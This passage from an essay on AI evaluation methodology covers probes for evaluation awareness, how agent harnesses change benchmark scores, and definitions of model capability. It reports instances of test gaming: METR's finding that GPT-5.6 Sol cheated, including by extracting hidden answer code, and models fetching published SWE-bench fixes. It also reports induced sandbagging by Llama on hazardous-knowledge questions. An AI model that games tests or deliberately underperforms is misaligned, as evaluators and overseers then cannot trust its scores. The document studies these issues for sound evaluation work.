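One of their designs let each feature move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. That is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a good score for this design doesn't mean purely random features would be good enough.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

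### Controls for an internal reading

Before comparing two models' evaluation awareness, a researcher should build several directions for each model from different wordings and report the score for every wording. The researcher should also run the meaningless directions through the same software as the real ones and choose the best layer in the same way. A score of 0.20 for a real direction is impressive if the meaningless directions average 0.05, but not if they average 0.19. The scoring texts should include tests that look like ordinary requests and ordinary requests that look like tests, preferably from several sources each.

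The directions also need checking on new datasets. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested four ready-made directions on a model prepared for studying unspoken awareness. One reached an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but each direction's median across four benchmarks was between 0.45 and 0.56, roughly chance.

Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score comes from the text and the network's basic design. If the copy scores the same, the score is not evidence of anything the model learned. If the trained model scores much higher, it has learned something that affects the score, but this could be the format of tests rather than their purpose.

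Even a reading that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers add the direction to the activations or remove it, and check whether the model's behavior changes. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to deliberately do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding their test-awareness direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model did not use the information in that direction when it underperformed.

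That failure is not conclusive, because the direction that best reveals a concept may not be the best one for changing behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A successful change also needs a control. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified features from a sparse autoencoder instead, the best one recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%.

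## Published agent scores and the software around the model

Buyers and regulators see published scores, but rarely measurements from inside a model. More and more of these scores come from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by calling tools. Researchers call the software around an agent its harness or scaffold. The harness controls what the model reads before each step, carries out its tool calls, passes back error messages and ends the run. A single weakness in the harness can affect hundreds of steps, so the same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

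### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released a set of turn-based games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games, whereas the best AI systems at the time scored below 1%. The score depends on whether a player finishes and on how many actions it needs compared with people.

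In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same unpublished games: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is minimal and identical for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction, which summarises older material when the record grows too long.

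ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the Standard score by up to 45 points but the Provider Adapter score by only about 3. One likely reason is that Astra had to spend much of its reasoning working out the game again with the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance.

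OpenAI had found the same weakness two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

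ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies and the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model does with its maker's features. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a developer who plans to use those features. Neither score measures the weights alone, because even the Standard harness determines what a model can remember.

A shared harness can also suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, so a harness that deletes this reasoning may lower their scores more than those of a model that writes fuller notes. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. ARC Prize replied that it uses standard settings to make comparisons fair.

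Many readers nevertheless saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside Sol's 7.8%, including in The Next Web's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. These are the scores for both models:

| | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
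| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol with the Standard harness, so the improvement was large even without the Provider Adapter. Because the scores in the right-hand column come from different games, the difference between them is not a reliable estimate of progress.

Comparisons with human performance also depend on the harness. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it ran in the Provider Adapter harness. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

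### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. In June, METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

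Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
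|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, but shorter under the other two.

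Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the task as instructed, but it may underestimate capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success gives credit for a different skill, finding loopholes. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

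METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

METR also believes the harness's prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure applies to Sol with METR's setup.

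If the evaluator can remove the opportunity to cheat, rerunning the test is better than rescoring it. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to repair 500 faults in public software, and automated tests check each repair. The published repairs are online, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched them in 71% of attempts in early runs. Liu and Han discarded those runs, blocked internet access and started again. Closing METR's loopholes would be harder, because the evaluator has to know about each one.

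### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper at ICML, argue that the harness often affects an agent's performance more than the model does. They limit the claim to long tasks and to leading models of comparable strength. To test it, they ran three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard with three harnesses of their own. The minimal harness had no retries or checks, the improved one added retries and better memory management, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages solved on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, averaged over two runs:

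| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, which averaged 18.48, and the variance between models on each harness, which averaged 2.37. The first average is 7.8 times the second, so harnesses made much more difference than models in this experiment.

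Most of that difference is a uniform shift in the models' scores. When the variance in the nine scores is split among the model, the harness and their combination, the harness alone accounts for about 88%, because the full harness helped all three models. This is a good reason not to compare one model's score under a full harness with another's under a minimal one, but it is weaker evidence that rankings depend on the harness.

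Zhang and colleagues report ranking reversals in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most possible with three harnesses, since at least two must agree on which of any two models is better. But random rankings would average 4.5 reversals, and some of the gaps between models are tiny. Kimi leads GPT-5.4 under the improved harness by one success in 200 attempts, and two of the six reversals would disappear without that lead.

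The ratio also depends heavily on which models are compared. Suppose a fourth model scored 40, 44 and 50 under the three harnesses. The average variance between models would rise from 2.37 to about 36, and the ratio would fall from 7.8 to about 0.5, even though the harnesses had not changed.

An experiment with a wider range of models shows this effect in real data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, crossed five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 63, on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks:

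| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues' ratio is about 0.12 for these scores, so the variance between models is roughly eight times the variance between harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores well below the leading models in every harness. On the other two benchmarks, which cover general terminal use and professional work, the same five models score much closer together in the same harnesses. The ratio there is about 1, so the choice of harness affects scores about as much as the choice of model.

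The choice between Claude and Astra depends on the harness. Astra's 19-task lead under PI is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's five-task lead under OpenHands is less certain because each score comes from a single run. *When Agents Fail* (2026), another crossed experiment, also reports that changing the harness can reverse model rankings within a benchmark.

Liu and Han measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run again. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of results changed when they switched harness, and the same percentage changed when they reran the same harness. On 445 other tasks, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses.

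Some effects were still large, and they went in opposite directions for different models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. Differences between models were much larger. On those 45 tasks, one Qwen model solved 10 to 15, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38.

The two experiments produced different results partly because they compared different kinds of harness. Zhang and colleagues included one without basic features, whereas Liu and Han used finished products. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) introduced a leaderboard to standardise agent tests, but its generalist harness can greatly lower a model's score on tasks it doesn't suit. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks with that harness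 and 68% with SWE-Agent, a harness for programming.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to almost 30,000 attempts from that leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. They found no clear difference between the overall variance from models and from harnesses, with about a 50% probability that either one was larger. The comparison is imprecise because they count each level of reasoning effort as a separate model and each benchmark has only two or three harnesses.

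Their results show more clearly what can be concluded from a ranking. The generalizability coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. As with prompts, adding tasks helps little. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models alone by at most about 0.10.

These experiments support the claim in ICML's position paper for closely matched models, especially when some of the harnesses lack features the task needs, but not for models that differ widely in ability or for well-made harnesses in general. When two leading models score a few points apart, the harness could explain the gap, so readers have reason to check whether both models used the same one. A gap of 50 points is unlikely to come from the harness alone.

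### Why a harness suits one model and not another

Li and colleagues read matched runs to find out why some pairings worked better. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly tried to edit a file without supplying the new content. In one task, Kimi finished its design, sent the same faulty edit four times and was left with no code. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen.

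PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. Astra usually set its own limits, which may help explain why it did well with PI's simple design.

Harnesses also differ in what they do when a reply reaches the output limit. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue and keeps its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn some credit. OpenCode, like PI, does not continue a reply that the limit has cut off, and Liu and Han link its low score with Qwen3.8-27B to this.

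Evidence is mixed on whether weaker models depend more on the harness. They might, because they make more of the errors that a good harness catches. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that models with lower average scores tended to vary more across harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73). When only fully correct work counted, the correlation was +0.16. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three harnesses on general assistant tasks. The largest difference within a model was 28 points, on the harder tasks, where Opus, the strongest Anthropic model, gained the most from a structured harness.

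### Comparing models and finding their limits

Comparing models requires a different setup from finding out how much a model can do. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparisons, such as mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model a single command-line tool and leaves the rest to the model. For assessing the limits of the best systems, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code. These products elicit more of what a model can do, but they make it harder to tell whether one model beat another because of its harness.

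A model does not always score highest with its maker's own product. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude got its highest score with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but it did better with OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. Astra never got its highest score with Codex, OpenAI's harness. The differences were between 1 and 8 points in single runs, so some may be due to chance. Even so, an evaluator who tests a model only with its maker's product cannot assume that the score shows the limit of what the model can do.

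A model's best honest score is therefore a lower bound on its capability, because a better setup may allow it to solve more tasks. Sol scored both 13.3% and 38.3% with the same weights, so the lower score was not the limit of its ability. This reasoning requires genuine successes, so METR's figure of over 270 hours is not a lower bound on the length of task that Sol can complete honestly.

The best score can also overestimate how well the model will do on new tasks. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good harnesses, and the model would solve half of a large pool of similar tasks with any of them. On 100 tasks from the pool, each harness's score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average nearly 58%. The model did solve those 58 tasks, but the evaluator should expect it to solve only 50 of the next 100. When all ten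 harnesses are tested on the same tasks, their errors are partly shared, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

Harnesses designed around particular tasks can inflate scores much more. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, tested with a hand-crafted harness for ARC-AGI-3, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly reflected the designers' knowledge of that game.

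This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter. OpenAI uses the same context features in its ordinary products, and ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games. Choosing the best of six effort levels could not have inflated the score much either, since the lowest of the six scores was 96.7%.

As with prompts, evaluators can avoid most of this inflation by choosing the harness on separate tasks. If they tune a separate harness for each model, they should also spend similar effort on each. Otherwise, a score gap caused by spending a month on model A's harness and a day on model B's can look like a difference between the models.

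These precautions matter most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A low score is more convincing if skilled people have tried several harnesses, checked the failed runs for stuck commands and cut-off replies, and still not found the skill after fixing those faults. For METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to using Codex and access to the model's raw reasoning, which can help an outside evaluator find such faults.

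Repeating the runs also matters. Liu and Han estimate that an evaluator with 45 tasks will detect a difference of about a dozen points only half the time, while one with 445 tasks will detect a 5-point difference four times in five. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 57 software packages for running evaluations and found that only 22.8% quantify the uncertainty in their scores.

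## Where the division between setup and system fails for language models

Repeating a test narrows the margin of error around a score but doesn't settle what the score describes. Of Russell's three tests, putting a camera in the observer's place tests the medium, changing a sense organ tests the body, and comparing observers with different histories tests past experience. All three assume that the observer stays the same while the evaluator changes something else. Five features of language models break this assumption. People and animals break it too, though usually to a lesser degree.

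### A prompt changes the model that reads it

A prompt gives the model a problem and instructions. It also temporarily configures the network, because everything in the prompt affects how the network processes the text that follows. Suppose an evaluator invents a language, puts fifty translated sentences in the prompt and asks the model to translate a new one. If the model succeeds, it got the vocabulary from the prompt, but its ability to learn the language from fifty examples came from the weights. The score therefore reflects both the weights and the prompt.

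Russell's camera test gives a misleading result here. Changing the separator between the examples in GPT-4o's prompt more than halved its score, although a person could have read the questions in both versions. The test therefore places the fault in the observer (the model) and not in the medium (the prompt). But the weights were the same in both runs, and changing one character in the prompt restored the score. Comparing histories doesn't help either, because the examples in a prompt act as history but arrive together with the stimulus.

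Volunteers in psychology experiments also get instructions and practice, and these can determine the result. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people. Experimenters can't give a rat instructions, so they have to train it to show it the task, and that training also changes the rat.

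A few words in a prompt can alter a model more than they would alter a person. But the evaluator can clear the prompt and start again with exactly the same model, whereas a rat that has learned a maze can't take the test again as a beginner.

### Where the model ends

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out that the network at the core of a language model can't produce text without a tokenizer and a procedure for choosing tokens. Companies may also add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's first message), tools, and filters that block some replies. Users can't always see these additions.

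Harding and Sharadin count only the network as the model and treat everything else, even the tokenizer, as background conditions, a choice they call largely conventional. Under their general rule, a feature can count as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation, so the boundary depends on what evaluators happen to vary. If a company adds the same hidden prompt to every test, the prompt can count as part of the model until a researcher gets access without it.

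The sense-organ test has no clear result here because nobody has settled whether the organ belongs to the observer. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which models did significantly better on ARC puzzles when the puzzles were split into tokens differently. If the tokenizer belongs to the setup, the lower score understated the model's ability. If it belongs to the system under test, the researchers tested two systems and both scores may be right.

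Russell met a similar problem in deciding where the causal chain behind a perception starts. A person who sees Jupiter is reacting to the planet, but also to the light at the surface of the eye and to the process in the optic nerve. Russell thought the choice of starting point was arbitrary.

When examiners test a person or an animal, the body gives them an obvious default boundary between the system and the setup. The boundary can still depend on the test. A driving test lets candidates wear their glasses, while an optician may ask patients to remove theirs. Clever Hans, a horse, could not add numbers on his own, but he and a questioner who knew the answer could do it jointly.

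Evaluators can avoid most of this difficulty by stating which parts they tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful reply of a certain kind. The model can still produce such replies, but the model and filter together cannot. These findings seem to conflict only if both are described as findings about "the model". A regulator worried about stolen weights needs the first finding, and a company buying the filtered product needs the second.

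### Formats that training puts into the weights

A developer who trains a model on thousands of lettered multiple-choice questions fits its weights to a format that later tests may use. GPT-5.2 scored about 14 points lower on ARC puzzles when Beger and colleagues replaced the usual digits with symbols. The researchers suspect that training had fitted the model to the digits. If they are right, the drop comes from both the evaluator's choice of notation and the model's weights.

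Comparing two models' training histories may not show whether a difference in their scores reflects a difference in ability. Suppose models A and B learned from the same mathematics texts, but only A also practised on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. If A scores higher than B on a mathematics test in that format, the difference comes from its training, but A may know no more mathematics than B.

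Switching to another format doesn't make the test neutral, because each format suits some models' training better than others'. Lettered options can lower the scores of small base models, and comparing the probabilities of bare labels may lower the scores of models trained for conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a base model that could not answer in the format required by a false-belief test, which checks whether a model understands that other people can be mistaken. The probabilities the model gave to alternative completions suggested that it did understand this.

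An evaluator could train both models briefly on the format, using unrelated content, then test them again. Harding and Sharadin regard a retrained model as a new model, because fine-tuning differs from the original training only in degree. But they accept that needing very little training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The more training a model needs, the weaker that evidence becomes.

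Students who have practised on past papers and rats that have run many mazes raise the same difficulty. But a teacher can ask students which papers they practised on, and an experimenter can raise rats that have never seen a maze. Outside evaluators usually can't find out which tasks a commercial model was trained on, because its training data is private.

### Scores that nobody can divide

Russell observes that what happens in nature results from several tendencies acting together. For a falling body, a physicist can calculate the pull of gravity and the resistance of the air separately and add them, but the effects of the setup and the model on a test score can't always be separated this way.

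Take the earlier example of a model that scores 40% on grid puzzles because it finds 80% of the rules but gets the layout right only half the time. These are its scores with one or both weaknesses removed:

| | Layout right half the time | Layout always right |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule for 80% of puzzles | 40% | 80% |
| Always finds the rule | 50% | 100% |

Fixing the layout alone adds 40 points and fixing the rule-finding alone adds 10, but fixing both adds 60, which is 10 more than the sum. The share of the 60 lost points attributed to the layout requirement is therefore 40 if the evaluator fixes the layout first and 50 if they fix it last, and the data provide no basis for choosing either order.

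Shares of variance can mislead in a related way. In the invented table of two models and two prompts, the model accounts for none of the variance, the prompt for 10% and their interaction for 90%. But the choice of model still matters, because replacing model A with model B under prompt 1 lowers the score by 15 points.

An interaction like this affects all three of Russell's tests. Each involves changing one thing and attributing the resulting difference to it, but when there is an interaction, the size of that difference depends on everything held fixed. The same difficulty arises in testing people, since one student may do better in essays and another in oral exams. How much larger the interactions are for models is an open question, but changing the punctuation between worked examples probably wouldn't change how a class of students ranks.

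The argument rules out dividing a score between model and setup, but many comparisons are still valid. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved the fewest Terminal-Bench tasks in each of the four harnesses that Li and colleagues tried. Without dividing any scores, an evaluator can report that it did worse than the other four models on those tasks in those harnesses.

### One network, many characters

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role. The same network can write as a patient tutor in one conversation and a rude customer in the next. In their example, a chatbot playing a guessing game claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, so it may never have settled on one. A psychological test of a chatbot may therefore have no single, stable subject to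 measure.

Personality questionnaires give some evidence about this. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item questionnaire about five broad traits, such as extraversion. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, and for those the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" therefore scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second.

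The gap between the average scores for the two kinds of statement measures a tendency to agree with anything. Here the gap is 2, and a respondent who always strongly agreed would get 4. The average was close to zero among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for each of the other two models. Some people also answer this way. GPT-4's gap was higher than 89% of people's, which was not a statistically significant difference.

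Sühr and colleagues also had each model complete another questionnaire, the BFI-2, 100 times under each of several prompt setups. In human samples, the questions fall into five groups, one for each trait, and answers within a group vary together. None of the models showed this pattern clearly under any setup. The test therefore isn't measurement invariant between people and these models, so a model's extraversion score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's.

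The reason the pattern is missing is less clear. The five groups describe how people differ from one another. If a model is a single individual, its repeated answers shouldn't be expected to show the same pattern, because one person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might not produce it either. If a model is a population, the researcher has to create its members. Without intervention, the models' answers varied too little for the analysis, so Sühr and colleagues gave the models short character descriptions, such as "I love to hike", or fixed the first answer. The missing pattern may partly reflect those descriptions.

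All three models are now old. More recently, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reworded the items of a personality questionnaire and found models' results less consistent and stable than people's. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have personalities at all.

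The comparison of histories is again problematic, because it requires each observer to stay the same from one question to the next. The argument from many witnesses is also weaker, because a hundred characters produced by one network are not independent witnesses.

Russell suggested that a thinker needs no permanent self and could be a series of thoughts connected by causal laws, as successive notes form a tune. By analogy, a single conversation may be a better subject for a personality test than the network, since each reply depends on what came before. People also behave differently at work and at home, but they have the same body and memories in both places.

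This argument is much weaker against tests of capability, because a correct proof is correct whichever character writes it. A character can hide an ability, as Llama did when researchers told it to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, but it can't reliably solve new problems that the network can't solve with that prompt. A genuine success by any character is therefore evidence of what the network can do, but one character's failure may be weak evidence about how others would perform.

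### Success under at least one setup

If no share of a score belongs to the weights, "this model can do arithmetic" needs a definition that doesn't depend on such a share. Harding and Sharadin start with one they think most researchers already use: a model can do a task if, under some setup, it does the task reliably across many questions. Failures under other setups don't show that the model lacks the ability, just as poor lighting doesn't remove an expert's ability to recognise a forged vase.

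This definition is too generous. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Under their conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do a task if and only if there is some setup under which it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without claiming that the model has intentions.

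They also propose a test of whether the model is trying to do the task. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant, such as replacing 23 with 24 in 23 + 34, but not when the evaluator only rewords the problem as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that obeys the instruction to output 57 fails, because it still answers 57 when the problem is 24 + 34. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and calculates the success rate from the rest.

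The condition helps distinguish the effects of different prompts. Solved examples can get a model to try the intended task, while an instruction to reason step by step makes success more likely once it tries. Safety training may leave a model able to write hate speech but much less likely to try. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a hard case, in which training works so well that no prompt can make the model try. Most people would then say that the model had lost the ability, although it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

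Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models using the setup that suits each model best, which puts A ahead in the invented table. This also handles interactions between model and setup, since the definition doesn't require isolating the model's own contribution.

Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because the definition then requires that no setup works, and an evaluator can try only a few. Discarding the outputs where the model didn't try can also mislead. If a model tries on five questions out of a hundred and gets all five right, its success rate when trying is 100%, but five answers are little evidence of reliability. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

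### When a failure doesn't count

Millière and Rathkopf address the opposite error, which is to infer from a system's failure that it lacks the ability. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and they distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide it.

Some evaluations impose an auxiliary task demand, such as having to state a judgement about grammar. Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" than when they ask it which sentence is better.

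A model can also fail a test because it does too little computation. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. In one test sentence, a person needed larger jars because something was too big, and the missing word was either "jars" or "glow sticks". After a few repetitions the model ranked "jars" higher, but after more it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher. Similarly, a student may fail at mental arithmetic but succeed with pen and paper.

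The remaining factor is interference inside the network. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network could learn a general method for these sums but still do badly on new ones because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. It improved after further training removed the memorised answers.

The two philosophical accounts differ on whether such a network has the ability if interference spoils its answers under every prompt. Harding and Sharadin's definition implies that it lacks the ability and that the training that removes the interference creates a new model. Millière and Rathkopf can say that the network already had the competence. Only measurements inside the network could support their claim, because by assumption no output shows the ability.

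Excusing failures in this way is risky because a determined defender can find an auxiliary factor behind almost any failure. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which models do badly without tools. People also have to count, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

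For Millière and Rathkopf, a task demand is auxiliary if the failure it causes comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to the system's normal successes. This is hard to check in a large network. An evaluator can more easily supply a counting tool and see whether the score recovers, but if the tool also does some of the reasoning, the recovery is weaker evidence that counting was an auxiliary demand.

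An evaluator should make the same excuses for models as for people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against ignoring people's slips in grammar while expecting nearly perfect accuracy from models. Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success because it used a different method from ours. A network can add if it uses a general method, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. They would use human abilities as a starting point when looking for abilities in models, without requiring the two to match in every respect.

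### Claims with limits, and what all setups share

The most cautious reply is to state the limits of a capability claim in the claim itself. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images and other inputs as well as text, defines three capabilities for one step of a task: doing the step without help, doing it when given the correct results of the earlier steps, and doing it when given false results. Suppose a model correctly calculates the difference between two bars on a chart 40% of the time without help, 90% of the time when given the right heights, and 10% of the time when given wrong ones. All three figures are true of the model, and together they suggest that it calculates well but reads charts badly.

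Limited claims avoid most of the objections because they don't depend on separating the model from everything else. But they predict less. A score over ten named prompts may not hold for an eleventh, and most users will write their own prompts.

Russell's idea of keeping what is common to all viewpoints seems broader, and some recent definitions of capability resemble it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, and treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance to stay above a baseline across a range of questions and prompts, and to be robust to small changes in wording.

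Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 new problems under one prompt and none under 99 others. By the second definition it lacks the capability, because its average is 0.95% and its success depends on the prompt's wording. But luck can't explain 95 correct answers, and if the prompt doesn't contain the answers or a method for finding them, the network must have worked them out. So the model is using a capability that it lacks under the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* has a separate category for "latent" capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, but "latent" poorly describes an ability the model uses successfully on 95 of 100 problems under that prompt.

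Real results can come close to this, as when Gemini solved ARCANA's electric-clock puzzles only with images added.

Harding and Sharadin's test for trying has a similar flaw. It requires the output to persist through irrelevant changes in wording, and this model's output doesn't, so an evaluator would discard the 95 correct answers as cases where the model wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin allow other tests, though, and they limit the changes to ones the model could encounter in use. A better test for a model like this would keep the prompt fixed and change the problems. Only a model that can solve the problems, rather than repeat a stored answer, will keep getting them right.

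Requiring results to be invariant across setups can also lead an evaluator to overestimate a model. A model that memorised the test questions may succeed under every setup yet be unable to solve a new problem of the same kind.

The idea works better in Russell's theatre because anyone who knows the laws of perspective can use the view from one seat to work out how tall an actor will look from the back row. Nobody has comparable laws for prompts. We can't work out GPT-4o's score with one separator from its scores with two others, so an evaluator who discards everything that varies loses results that nobody can reconstruct from the rest.

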